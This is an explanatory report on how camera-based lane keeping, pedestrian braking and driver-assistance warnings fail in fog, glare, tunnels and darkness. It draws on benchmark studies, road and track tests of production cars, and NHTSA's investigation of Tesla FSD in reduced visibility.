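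A network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of mostly clear daytime images, reached a mean IoU of 38.0% on ACDC. Pan and colleagues measured 75.6% for a related network on Cityscapes itself. The networks aren't identical, but the drop is probably 30 points or more. On ACDC, roads and cars still scored above 70%, while traffic signs scored 28% and the sky only 44%.

Newer networks would probably show a much smaller drop, since the tested network was a fairly old design even in 2021. Still, Sakaridis and colleagues found that high accuracy required labelled images from the difficult conditions. This suggests that the clear-weather network failed partly because it had not learned from such images, as well as because the camera could not record some of the scene.

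### Shadows and reflections added by computer

Real recordings rarely show the same road with and without a misleading shadow. For *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore built 94 scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and varied one thing at a time. They added 14 types of disturbance, including railing shadows, reflections of the sun on the road and tyre marks. Their benchmark, LanEvil++, tests lane detectors trained on 40,000 undisturbed images from the same simulator.

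Across seven detectors, F1 fell by 10.5 points on average. The mildest disturbances lowered it by 6.9 points and the most severe by 33.9. Shadows, which Zhang and colleagues name as the most damaging type, did lower accuracy the most when it was measured point by point along each line. But in their results, reflections lowered F1 more on average, by 13.4 points compared with 12.8 for shadows. F1 may fall more than accuracy because a line with too many misplaced points counts as missed altogether.

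A high score on undisturbed images did not guarantee a small loss on disturbed ones. GANet fell from 83.3 to 68.6, while LaneFormer, which started only slightly higher, fell from 86.1 to 75.7. In a small trial with 100 images for each combination, a shadow and a reflection together reduced GANet's accuracy by 9.2 points. Single disturbances reduced it by 7.5 points on average, so the losses did not add up when conditions were combined.

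The researchers also used the simulator to test detectors trained on real images. LaneATT, trained on CULane, scored 76.7 on that collection but 56.0 on LanEvil++. When trained on TuSimple, a collection of highway images, it scored 96.8 on TuSimple and 48.3 on LanEvil++. These drops reflect both the disturbances and the artificial look of the simulator, so they don't measure how much a real shadow would lower the score. They do show that a detector that scores about 97% on one collection may do much worse on another.

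None of these three benchmarks has a tunnel class. BDD100K's 129 labelled tunnel images would give only a rough result, even if developers set all of them aside for testing. For a detector that is right in 80% of the images, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, so a moderate loss of accuracy in tunnels could go unnoticed. Separate results for the entrance, interior and exit would be less precise because each would have fewer images.

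### Models that answer questions or drive

Lane detectors only find lanes, and other software decides how to steer. End-to-end models compute the driving decision directly from camera images. Vision-language models process images and text together, so they can answer questions about a scene, and some can also drive.

Zhang and colleagues tested four vision-language driving models (DriveLM, Dolphins and two versions of OmniDrive) on six-frame clips from their simulated scenes. Each clip came with questions about the road, the traffic and the right action to take. ChatGPT scored how closely the answers matched the expected ones. The average score fell by only 2.0 points out of 100 with the disturbances and by 0.6 with shadows. At the highest severity, it fell by 9.1 points.

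These scores don't show that the models handle shadows better than lane detectors do, because many questions have the same answer whether or not a shadow crosses the road, and a vague answer can still earn a good score. The paper also reports fine-tuning the models on LanEvil++ but describes the benchmark's language part as test data only, so it is unclear how unfamiliar the scenes were. Asking the questions without the picture would be a useful check, because a model that scores equally well without it isn't relying on it. Another benchmark, DriveBench, does this with 12 models.

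Driving tests are more informative here. Zhang and colleagues connected OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and LMDrive, a vision-language model that drives, to the simulator, so that each decision changed what the camera saw next. They observed wrong decisions that led to crashes, which shows that a misleading pattern on the road can affect the steering as well as the lane score, at least in simulation. These tests can't be used to estimate a crash rate for real roads, because the researchers built the scenes to mislead the software.

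### How software can flag an unfamiliar picture

Benchmarks compare the software's answers with labels made by people. The software has no such labels on the road, so it needs another way to detect unfamiliar images. Most methods compute a number for each image and raise an alarm when that number crosses a threshold.

The simplest number is the maximum softmax probability, the network's confidence in its preferred answer:

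*s* = maxᵢ *p*ᵢ

A low value triggers the alarm, so this method fails when the network is confident about an unfamiliar picture. The percentages depend only on the differences between the internal scores *z*ᵢ, whereas the energy score also uses their overall size:

*E* = −log Σᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ)

Familiar pictures tend to have lower energy. The white blob that the traffic-light network classified as a red light had scores of 4, 0 and 1. If a familiar red light gets 10, 6 and 7, the confidence in red is again 94%, because the differences between the scores are the same. The energy is −10.1 for the familiar light and −4.1 for the blob, so a threshold of −7 would separate them. If the blob produced large scores, its energy would not distinguish it from a familiar light either.

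A third method looks at the features, the list of numbers *f* that the network computes shortly before its answer. It measures how far they lie from the average μ of the training pictures:

*D*² = (*f* − μ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*f* − μ)

The matrix *C* describes how the features normally vary. A deviation of 5 is unremarkable in a feature that typically varies by 10, but very unusual in one that varies by 1. This method can detect strange pictures even when the software gives a confident answer. It may also flag an odd-looking lorry that does not affect the lane.

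Developers can also train several networks from different random starting values and compare their estimates. Five estimates of the distance from the car's centre to the left line agree closely if they fall between 1.7 and 1.8 metres, but if they range from 1.2 to 2.6 metres, at least some of them must be wrong. Disagreement is easy to interpret, but running five networks takes about five times the computing power of running one, and networks all trained without tunnel pictures may make the same mistake.

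According to *GFSR*, the usual confidence value in lane detection estimates whether a line exists, but is a poor guide to whether the software has put it in the right place. *GFSR* adds an output trained to predict a candidate line's overlap with the true line, and uses it in ranking the candidates. This output alone raised F1 at the stricter IoU of 0.75 from 64.1 to 65.0. The network learned to predict overlap from CULane, so its predictions may also be wrong on unfamiliar roads. Lane detectors also generally don't measure how visible, continuous or worn the markings are, which would be useful information for a warning, according to *Deep Learning-Based Road Lane Quality Assessment from Egocentric Dashcam Video* (2026).

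Researchers commonly compare alarm methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Another measure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection: with the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, it is the share of familiar pictures that also trigger the alarm. (Some papers reverse the roles and accept 95% of the familiar pictures, then count the unfamiliar ones that slip through.)

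A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the alarm scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 that catches 95% of unfamiliar pictures also flags about 43% of familiar ones. Reducing that 43% to 5% requires an AUROC of about 0.99. Results also depend heavily on which unfamiliar pictures a test uses. If the familiar pictures show sunny roads, for example, heavy snow is much easier to detect than slightly worn paint.

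Sakaridis and colleagues designed a stricter test for ACDC. The software must give a confidence value for every pixel, and it scores best when these values are high where people could recognise the scene and low where they could not. The team found that simple confidence values left considerable room for improvement.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a detector catches 95% of degraded road segments and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones, and that 1% of all segments are degraded. Out of 10,000 segments, 100 are degraded and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900. The share of alarms that are right is

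95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

If each segment is 100 metres long, driving all 10,000 at 100 km/h takes ten hours. The driver would get about 59 warnings an hour, about 50 of them false. Few people would keep paying attention to such warnings. At the 43% false-positive rate from the example above, only about 2% of the warnings would be correct.

To make half of the alarms correct, developers would have to reduce the false-positive rate to just under 1% without missing more degraded segments. If they instead required two independent checks to agree, the pair would catch 90% of degraded segments and raise false alarms on only 0.25% of good ones, so 78% of alarms would be correct. But two checks on the same picture are seldom independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

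A car could make its warnings much more useful by using a map and the time of day to anticipate poor conditions. Suppose that 30% of segments at tunnel exits facing a low sun are degraded. The same detector would then be right in 89% of its alarms there. The car would still need a way to detect trouble in unexpected places.

The car also doesn't have to pass every doubtful alarm on to the driver. It could first slow down slightly, leave a larger gap or rely more on its other sensors, and warn the driver only if the problem continues. At Level 2, however, a late warning leaves the driver less time to take over. In this example, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm, because only 5 of the 9,410 segments without one are degraded. That holds only if the detector catches 95% of the problems on real roads, including problems that its developers never tested. The same calculation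 applies to carmakers' own software for detecting degraded vision.

### How much better training helps

Adding real images from the new conditions is often the most effective remedy, even in small numbers. Zhang and colleagues trained LaneATT only on simulated roads, and it scored 69.3 on CULane, compared with 76.7 after training on CULane itself. Fine-tuning it on just 100 CULane images raised the score to 74.0, over 60% of the way to the higher score. On TuSimple, 100 images made up about half of the corresponding difference. This is encouraging for tunnels, since any carmaker could collect 100 well-chosen images. But detecting lanes at a tunnel exit is a different problem from detecting them in CULane's Beijing traffic, and training cannot recover a line that the camera did not record.

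Training on simulated images also helped when the test used the same simulator. The score of the detector trained on CULane rose from 56.0 to 68.4 on LanEvil++ after training on LanEvil++'s undisturbed images, and fell by only 0.5 points on CULane. The gain is weak evidence that the detector would handle real shadows better, because it also learned what the simulator's images look like.

Another approach is to alter real pictures. *HG-Lane* (2026) uses an image generator to turn existing lane pictures into snow, rain, fog, night and dusk scenes while keeping the lines in place, so the original labels still apply. Drawing the labelled lines into the outline that guides the generator raised F1 by 1.7 points. Generated fog may not hide lines as real fog does, and if it leaves them too clear, the detector will train on an easier task than it faces on the road.

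Zhang and colleagues looked for difficult training images in which the network focused on the wrong areas, and blended those areas into other images. Disturbances had lowered the accuracy of the two detectors they tested by 5.3 and 4.4 points, and this method raised accuracy under disturbances by 4.2 points. Other ways of varying the training images raised it by 1.2 points on average. They also reported that a related method raised the accuracy of two vision-language models by 3.8 points. Disturbances had lowered those models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.4 points, so part of the gain probably comes from better answers in general.

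Adaptation methods use unlabelled pictures from the new conditions, which are much cheaper to collect than labelled ones. On ACDC, the unadapted network scored 38.0%. FDA, which transforms the training pictures to resemble the new ones, raised this to 45.7%, but four other methods, AdaptSegNet, ADVENT, BDL and CRST, scored below the unadapted network. Sakaridis and colleagues concluded that adaptation achieved at best a small part of the gain from full labelling. These methods date from 2021 or earlier, and later ones perform considerably better.

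Adaptation was also unreliable when Zhou and Shao compared lane detectors on CARLANE, a benchmark for moving from simulation to real roads. An adaptation method called DANN raised one detector's accuracy from 79.6% to 84.0% on one part of the benchmark and from 87.4% to 88.7% on another, but lowered it from 88.2% to 85.3% on the third. Their own model did better on all three without seeing any pictures from the new conditions. Most detectors start from typical lane positions learned in training and then adjust them, but theirs starts from random positions, so it depends less on where lanes lay in the training pictures.

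A better general design can improve results more than a method made for one condition. *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (2020), which introduced LaneATT, reported that LaneATT outperformed a method designed for night and shadow scenes on both of those classes in the CULane dataset.

### What recorded pictures leave out

In a recorded image, the camera's exposure is already fixed. If the exposure was wrong and the picture came out white or black, the benchmark can't show whether another camera would have recorded the lane line. Developers may also discard such pictures because nobody can label them, which would make the benchmark easier than real driving. ACDC's matching pictures of the same scenes in clear conditions make labeling easier for fog and darkness, but they don't capture the moment when a camera adjusts to a sudden change in light.

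Scores for single frames also don't show how errors are distributed over time. A drive through a one-kilometre tunnel at 100 km/h produces 1,080 frames at 30 frames a second. If the software misses the line in 2% of them, it misses it in about 22 frames. These misses would hardly matter if they were scattered through the tunnel, because the car can bridge a gap of one frame. If all 22 come in a row at the exit, the car travels about 20 metres without a detected line.

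On the road, each steering correction changes the next picture. A small error may correct itself, or it may turn the car until the true lane line leaves the middle of the view and the next error is larger. Tests on recorded pictures can't show which would happen, because the pictures stay the same whatever the software outputs. The tests also leave out the driver. They count a false lane line as one false detection, whether an attentive driver would overrule it at once or an inattentive driver would let it steer the car towards a barrier.

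## Road and track tests of cars on sale

Researchers drive production cars to see what a car does once its software has lost the lane line, because recorded images can't show this. They record the view ahead, the steering and the dashboard display together. They mostly test lane keeping on public roads, where worn paint and bad weather are easy to find. They test emergency braking for pedestrians on a closed track with a mannequin, because the car may not stop.

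### Lane keeping in 62 car models

*OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025) presents data from 389 hours of driving in 62 car models. It uses "LKA", short for lane keeping assist, to mean systems that steer continuously to hold the middle of the lane, so its results apply to Level 2 driving more directly than the name suggests.

Three professional drivers recorded 323 of the 389 hours of driving in and around Tampa, Florida, from May 2024, in 19 car models rented at the airport. They drove on two interstate highways and a two-lane rural road, and left lane keeping on unless the car swerved badly or the system switched itself off. The other 66 hours came from car owners around the world, often with a person steering.

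A device on the windscreen filmed the road and read the messages that the car's computers exchange over the controller area network (CAN), the car's internal network. Carmakers don't publish the meaning of many of these messages, so the team had to decode some of them by comparing them with what the car was doing. In some models, the team could tell from the messages whether the car had detected each lane line. The device also ran the lane detection of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, without letting it steer, which gave the researchers a second estimate of where the lines were.

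From openpilot's distances to the two lines, they computed how far the car was from the middle of the lane:

lane deviation = (*d*left + *d*right) / 2

Distances are positive to the right and negative to the left. If the lines are 1.3 metres to the left and 2.1 metres to the right, the average is 0.4, so the car is 0.4 metres left of centre.

GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, labelled the video by weather, light, traffic and the state of the markings. On a sample of 2,000 images, its labels matched human labels more than 94% of the time, and its mistakes tended to make conditions look worse than they were. The only labels for light were daylight, night, and night with street lighting, so the model put the moments when drivers went through tunnels or into sun glare in the same classes as ordinary driving. To count the failures at tunnel exits, someone would have to search the video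 for them.

### Faded paint, pale concrete and sharp bends

The team analysed the failures in a separate paper, *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025). They treated a deviation of more than 0.25 metres as an anomaly, and a deviation of more than 0.65 metres, or any disengagement of the system, as a critical failure. A car 1.85 metres wide, centred in a 3.35-metre lane, has 0.75 metres to spare on each side, so a deviation of 0.65 metres leaves it 10 centimetres from the line.

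The definition counts it as a failure when a car switches off its lane keeping because it can't detect the lines, even though switching off with a clear warning may be the right response.

On flat, fairly straight roads with clear markings, the cars stayed within about 0.2 metres of the centre. Failures most often involved faded markings, low contrast between line and pavement, or sharp curves. In the dataset paper, Wang and colleagues attribute more than 60% of the recorded disengagements to some form of poor visibility. Faded markings were most harmful when combined with poor light, complicated road layouts or bad weather.

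These are shares of failures, so they don't measure how much each condition raises the risk. If poor visibility affected 30% of the driving and accounted for 60% of the disengagements, disengagements were 3.5 times as frequent in poor visibility as in good. If it affected 60% of the driving, they were equally frequent in both. The drivers sought out difficult roads, so poor visibility could have affected that much of their driving. Wang and colleagues call the three main factors statistically significant but give no odds ratios for them.

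In one recording, on a pale concrete road with white lines, a car drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left while a large truck was passing on the left, and the driver took over. In the January 2025 version of the dataset paper, Wang and colleagues describe a sudden downpour in which a car ended up more than a metre to the right before its lane keeping switched off. They also report that white lines with black borders, which road authorities use to make paint stand out on concrete, sometimes made the steering unsteady. These lines have high contrast, but their pattern differs from that of a plain bright stripe.

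For curves, the researchers do give an effect size. They fitted a straight line to the deviations near the middle of bends:

deviation in metres = −8.327 · κ + 0.214

Here κ is the curvature (1 divided by the radius in metres). The fit explains about two thirds of the variation (*R*² = 0.673). Curvature shifts the car towards the outside by less than a centimetre on a motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, and by about 8 centimetres on a ramp with a radius of 100 metres.

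The fitted line describes typical behaviour, but in one sharp left-hand bend, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 metres to the right. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is a limit that carmakers put on steering torque, or on how fast it may change, so that the system can't wrench the wheel. Better cameras would not overcome such a limit. They calculate that the required rate of change grows with the cube of the speed, so a car that enters the same bend at 120 km/h instead of 100 needs its steering torque to build up 1.7 times as fast.

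The researchers also trained two statistical models to predict failures from the road and the conditions. In this collection, curvature and lane markings mattered most, followed by weather and light, although light also affects how well lane markings stand out.

### When the display keeps showing a detected lane

In the United States, 86.3% of model-year 2023 vehicles had lane keeping assist. For most drivers, the only sign of whether the car has found the lane is a small symbol on the dashboard. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how far drivers can rely on it.

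They started from the difficult part of OpenLKA, about 82 hours in one-minute clips. Of the 41 models in it, 16 transmitted the displayed status in a form that the researchers could decode. After removing three models and many clips with faulty or doubtful data, they had 39,800 seconds, or about 11 hours, from eight Toyota and Lexus models, four Hyundais and one Honda. For each second, they compared three signals:

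- whether the car's status was "detected" or "not detected"
- whether openpilot's confidence in the lane line was below 0.5
- whether the driver steered unusually hard within the next three seconds

Any of the three can be wrong. The car's own camera may detect a line that openpilot misses, and a driver may steer hard because the road bends. Yang and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from medicine for judging several imperfect tests when none of them gives a certain diagnosis. It assumes that each second was either good or degraded, meaning the lines were hard to make out, and that nobody knows which.

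Let π be the share of degraded seconds. Each signal has a sensitivity *Se*, the probability that it indicates trouble in a degraded second, and a specificity *Sp*, the probability that it doesn't in a good one. If the signals err independently, the probability of a "detected" display together with low openpilot confidence and no hard steering is

π · (1 − *Se*₁) · *Se*₂ · (1 − *Se*₃) + (1 − π) · *Sp*₁ · (1 − *Sp*₂) · *Sp*₃

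where 1 is the display, 2 is openpilot and 3 is the driver. Three yes-or-no signals can combine in eight ways. The researchers looked for the values that best reproduced how often each combination occurred.

They estimated that 13% of the seconds were degraded. With their other estimates, the first term is 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.80 × 0.71, or 0.039, and the second term is 0.87 × 0.84 × 0.01 × 0.94, or 0.007. So when the display showed a detected lane, openpilot was unsure and the driver did nothing special, about 85% of the seconds were degraded.

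The display's sensitivity was 47% (95% confidence interval 34% to 62%). It was 46% for Toyota and Lexus, 44% for Hyundai and 79% for the Honda. In a simpler count, the status was "not detected" in 1,818 of the 4,054 seconds with low openpilot confidence, or 45%.

Yang and colleagues looked at every stretch of at least two seconds in which openpilot's confidence stayed low. In half of these, the displayed status never changed to "not detected". When it did change, it typically did so within the first second, so a driver gains little by waiting longer for the warning.

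A "detected" symbol was therefore less informative than it appears. Of the seconds with a "detected" status, 92% were good, compared with 87% of all seconds. The "not detected" status was informative but often wrong. Of the seconds with that status, 30% were degraded, compared with 13% of all seconds, but the other 70% were good. In everyday driving, where fewer seconds are degraded, the 30% would be lower.

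The estimated state follows openpilot's confidence so closely that the 47% mostly measures how often the car's display agrees with openpilot, which uses a second camera. This is a reasonable comparison because Wang and colleagues found openpilot's lane detection more confident than the cars' own systems, so a line that openpilot has difficulty detecting is probably difficult for the car too. The two cameras may also fail at the same time. When Yang and colleagues repeated the estimate with different amounts of correlation between these failures, the display's sensitivity was between 39% and 45%, slightly below the original 47%.

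### Night, worn lines and differences between makes

If the display tracked the visibility of the lines, it should show "not detected" more often as the lines get worse. The table gives the odds of a "not detected" status compared with clear markings or, for night, with daylight. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Condition | All cars | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
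|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast markings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 1.92* |
| Faded markings | 0.99 | 0.55 | 2.11* | 2.60* |
| Hidden markings | 1.94 | 3.54* | 1.54 | 0.38* |
| Night | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.16* | 0.02* |

Across all cars, faded paint made no difference to how much of the time displays showed "not detected". Hyundai and Honda displays showed it for more of the time on faded lines than on clear ones, while Toyota displays showed it for less, in 21% of seconds compared with 31%. The length of each warning partly explains these differences. Toyota warnings appeared about as often on faded lines as on clear ones but seemed to end sooner. In the Hyundais, a typical warning lasted 5 seconds on clear lines and 14 seconds on faded ones, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel almost 400 metres.

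The model of car alone predicted the status fairly well, and adding all the road and light conditions improved the prediction modestly. This suggests that carmakers set different thresholds for the symbol. The researchers also had to choose some thresholds themselves, such as a probability below 0.5 for the Honda, and the cars drove on different roads. The Honda's good result comes from one model and 80 clips. It is evidence that a more complete display is possible, but not that one brand is safer than another.

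The speed results need similar care. In Wang and colleagues' predictive model, lane keeping was less reliable above about 98 km/h, whereas in Yang and colleagues' data, an extra 30 km/h roughly halved the odds of a "not detected" status. Fast roads tend to have wider bends and better paint, so a car may detect the lines more easily there but have more trouble following them.

### What a missing warning costs

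Yang and colleagues judged the consequences of "silent" seconds, in which the display showed a detected lane while openpilot's confidence was low, by how far the car moved sideways over the next three seconds. There were 216 silent seconds per hour of this difficult driving. In 78% of them the driver was already steering, mostly through a sharp turn at low speed, so the missing warning probably mattered little.

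In the remaining 22%, or 48 seconds an hour, the driver applied little torque to the wheel and apparently let the system steer. The researchers compared these seconds with others in which the driver was equally passive but openpilot's confidence was high.

| Over the next three seconds, driver not steering | Openpilot confident | Openpilot unsure, display "detected" |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread of position in the lane | 4.2 cm | 12.2 cm |
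| Car moved sideways by more than 50 cm | 6% | 46% |
| The same, on straight road only | 3% | 36% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the car's sideways position. Some of the difference comes from speed and road shape, since the median speed was 36 km/h in the silent seconds and 92 km/h in the others. After adjusting for speed, road shape and car model, Yang and colleagues estimated the extra spread at 5.4 centimetres, an increase of about 60%.

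The adjustment doesn't remove one weakness in this result. The car's sideways position comes from openpilot, and the silent seconds are by definition those in which openpilot's estimate of the line was uncertain. If that estimate jumps about, the car appears to move even when it is driving straight. The researchers acknowledge the problem and point out that the difference is just as large by day and on clear markings, where the readings should be most reliable. But the estimate was uncertain in those silent seconds too. They propose a test that would settle the matter by matching the car's precise satellite position to a lane map.

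A larger sideways spread leaves a driver less time to react if the drift continues, but even if the figures are accurate, it doesn't mean the car crashed or even crossed a line. The night figures are based on only 61 silent seconds with a passive driver, compared with 410 by day, and the highway figures on 55. More than a third of these seconds had clear markings, so a driver who sees clear markings can't rule out the problem.

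### Why darkness can help with lines and hide people

Surprisingly, the status was "not detected" less often at night (12% of seconds) than by day (21%). The difference was not statistically significant across all cars, but it was in the same direction for all three makes. The Honda's status was "not detected" in one of its 1,475 night seconds.

Headlights are a plausible explanation, because the glass beads in road paint reflect their light back toward the car and asphalt mostly doesn't. The beads don't give the paint this advantage in daylight. In a set of road images from Poland, lines were on average 1.8 times as bright as the road by day, 3 times as bright at night, and 1.5 times as bright in daytime glare or rain (Weber contrasts of 0.8, 2.0 and 0.5).

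This account fits the motorway measurements by Biermeier and colleagues, in which retroreflectivity predicted a line's contrast at night. Pale concrete was the worst surface in the Florida tests, but it should also be less of a problem after dark, as long as the beads are intact and dry.

Night was nevertheless one of the harder classes in the CULane benchmark. Its images come from Beijing streets, where traffic hides the lane lines and the many lamps make them stand out less, while the Florida drivers spent much of their time on interstates. Darkness may make well-kept lines easier to detect on an open road but poor ones harder to detect in a crowded city.

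A pedestrian's dark clothing has no reflective glass beads and returns little of the headlight beam. The background is also dark, and dipped beams light the legs before the rest of the body. The camera can use a longer exposure to gather more light, but this blurs anyone walking across the road.

The software also has to detect a person from much further away than a lane marking. A car can hold its lane using the paint directly ahead, where the headlights are strongest. Stopping from 100 km/h takes about 48 metres with hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, plus 14 metres if the system takes half a second to respond. The total of 62 metres is slightly more than the 60-metre range of dipped beams.

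Training pictures also limit pedestrian detection at night, because the people who label them can miss a pedestrian in the dark too. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) proposes detecting people in infrared images, which hardly depend on visible light, and copying the labels to ordinary pictures of the same scene. Cars now on the road rely mainly on ordinary colour cameras.

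### Braking for a mannequin at night

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. Systems that detect pedestrians reduce the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27%, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers. IIHS crash data showed no such reduction on unlit roads at night.

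In 2022, IIHS began to rate how well cars brake automatically for pedestrians in the dark. According to Autoblog (2022), IIHS drove 23 midsize cars, SUVs and pickups towards an adult mannequin. The vehicles travelled at 12 and 25 mph (about 20 and 40 km/h) when the mannequin crossed the road, and at 25 and 37 mph (about 40 and 60 km/h) when it stood near the edge of the lane. Nineteen of the 23 earned one of the top two ratings by day, compared with 11 at night.

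Only four vehicles received the highest night rating: the Ford Mustang Mach-E, Nissan Pathfinder, Toyota Camry and Toyota Highlander. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that the vehicles that earned no credit barely slowed or didn't slow at all in several tests, even with their high beams on. Since 2024, IIHS has run the adult pedestrian tests only in the dark.

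*Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (2024), by Kidd and other IIHS researchers, covers a much larger set of these tests, with 5,894 trials of 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. With low beams at night, the cars braked later and lost less speed than in daylight or with high beams. The comparison leaves out the worst outcomes in every lighting condition, because the researchers excluded trials in which the car didn't brake at all.

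Both results suggest that more light would help. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested this with three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h. They lit a crosswalk at 0, 10 or 20 lux (20 lux is the American federal recommendation) and dressed a mannequin in four ways. The cars hit it in 59% of 167 trials. The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact without street lighting, where 100% means the car stopped in time.

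| Clothing and headlights | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black, low beams | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black with reflective jacket, low beams | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips, low beams | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Switching from low to high beams reduced the Mazda's impact speed from about 28 to 13 km/h. This cut the energy of the impact by more than three quarters, because that energy grows with the square of the speed. Street lighting at 20 lux helped the Mazda even more when the mannequin wore black, with a speed reduction of 84%, but it made almost no difference when the mannequin wore white. The Honda never braked for the jacket or the strips at any light level.

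The reflective strips ran along the limbs and joints, where they help human drivers recognise a walking person. The Mazda braked for a mannequin in plain black but not for the same mannequin wearing the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have registered separate bright pieces instead of a human figure. This is an out-of-distribution failure, because the reflective figure was brighter than the black one but harder for the system to recognise. The Forester stopped in all but one of its 53 trials, so the failure isn't inherent in camera-based braking.

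The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeated a 2019 test in which none of the cars had avoided the mannequin at night. Current versions of the same four models, tested at the same speed of 40 km/h, avoided 60% of the collisions. The Toyota Camry avoided every night collision, Carscoops reported. According to a summary in Topgir's *How Automatic Emergency Braking Improved Pedestrian Detection from 0 to 60%*, the Tesla Model 3 avoided four out of five and the Honda Accord two out of five. If the fourth car, a Chevrolet Malibu, also had five runs, it must have avoided one collision.

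AAA then dressed the mannequin in the fluorescent, reflective shirt and trousers that American road workers wear. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) reports that the cars avoided 95% of the collisions by day. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better braking to a complete loss of detection. Kidd and Spivey had wondered whether reflective strips on bright fabric, unlike those on black, would let the software still recognize a human outline, but they apparently did not for at least one of AAA's cars.

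### What the choice of cars, roads and dates leaves out

Five runs are too few to measure reliability well. A car that avoids the collision only 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of avoiding it in all five runs. The Camry's earlier top rating from IIHS makes luck a less likely explanation for its result, but testing only one car of each model can't show how much performance varies between cars.

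The track conditions are also close to ideal. AAA tested on straight, flat, dry asphalt, and dealers calibrated the sensors of every car except the Tesla, whose maker doesn't require it. A family car may have a dirty windscreen and be driven on wet roads. The AAA and crosswalk tests at 40 km/h are also a poor guide to how cars perform on faster roads, since doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance.

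The lane-keeping recordings have the opposite bias, because the researchers chose difficult roads and then, for the analyses of failures and displays, the difficult parts of the drives. The rates of disengagement and of missing warnings are therefore higher than they would be in ordinary driving. The comparison between conditions can also be wrong, because drivers who turn the system off where it swerves badly leave few recordings of the worst places.

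Test results can also become outdated within the life of a car as its software changes. AAA's result went from 0% to 60% in six years. *Silence Is Not Assurance* came out in 2026, but its Florida recordings date from mid-2024, and carmakers can now change how a car brakes or steers with an update over a mobile connection. An update can also make a system worse in a condition that nobody retests.

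Carmakers know what the official mannequin looks like, and Kidd and Spivey warn that using the same target every time may encourage software that handles little else. They recommend varying its clothing. Test organisations could also vary the light. None of these braking tests put the mannequin just beyond a tunnel exit or in front of a low sun, where a car's camera may need a third of a second to adjust its exposure. At 40 km/h, the car covers almost 4 metres in that time, about half the distance it needs to brake to a stop.

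## Defect investigations and crash reports

Investigators study failures that happened on public roads, so their cases include the low sun, dust and inattentive owners that track tests leave out. In the United States, two federal agencies do most of this work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects that affect a whole series of cars, and can order a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examines individual crashes and determines their probable cause, but it can only recommend changes.

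NHTSA usually investigates possible defects in two stages. In a preliminary evaluation, it collects reports and questions the manufacturer. If the concern still looks serious, it begins an engineering analysis, with more detailed questions and tests, and then either seeks a recall or closes the case. An open investigation doesn't mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

### From four crashes to 3.2 million cars

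Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and changes lanes on motorways and city streets, but it is partial automation (Level 2), so the driver must supervise it throughout. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four crashes in which a Tesla drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one crash killed a pedestrian and another caused an injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars.

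The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023 in Rimrock, Arizona. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The dates suggest that the crash prompted the update, but NHTSA doesn't give Tesla's reason.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had counted nine crashes, still with one death, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents. The number of cars rose to an estimated 3,203,754, partly because the investigation now included models up to 2026. This is the number of cars with FSD, not the number that have failed.

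NHTSA also changed its description of the suspected defect from a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility (2024) to a failure to detect that the system's vision had deteriorated and to warn the driver (2026). The new description is stricter about detecting the problem and warning the driver, but more lenient about how the car drives in poor visibility. Neither cameras nor people can see through thick fog, so it would make little sense to require a car to drive normally in it. But a regulator can reasonably require a Level 2 car to recognise the fog and warn the driver in time.

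### Late warnings and lost vehicles

In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. At the same time, it released a software update to detect degraded camera performance. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In these too, FSD either missed the problem or left the driver too little time to react. In each one, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

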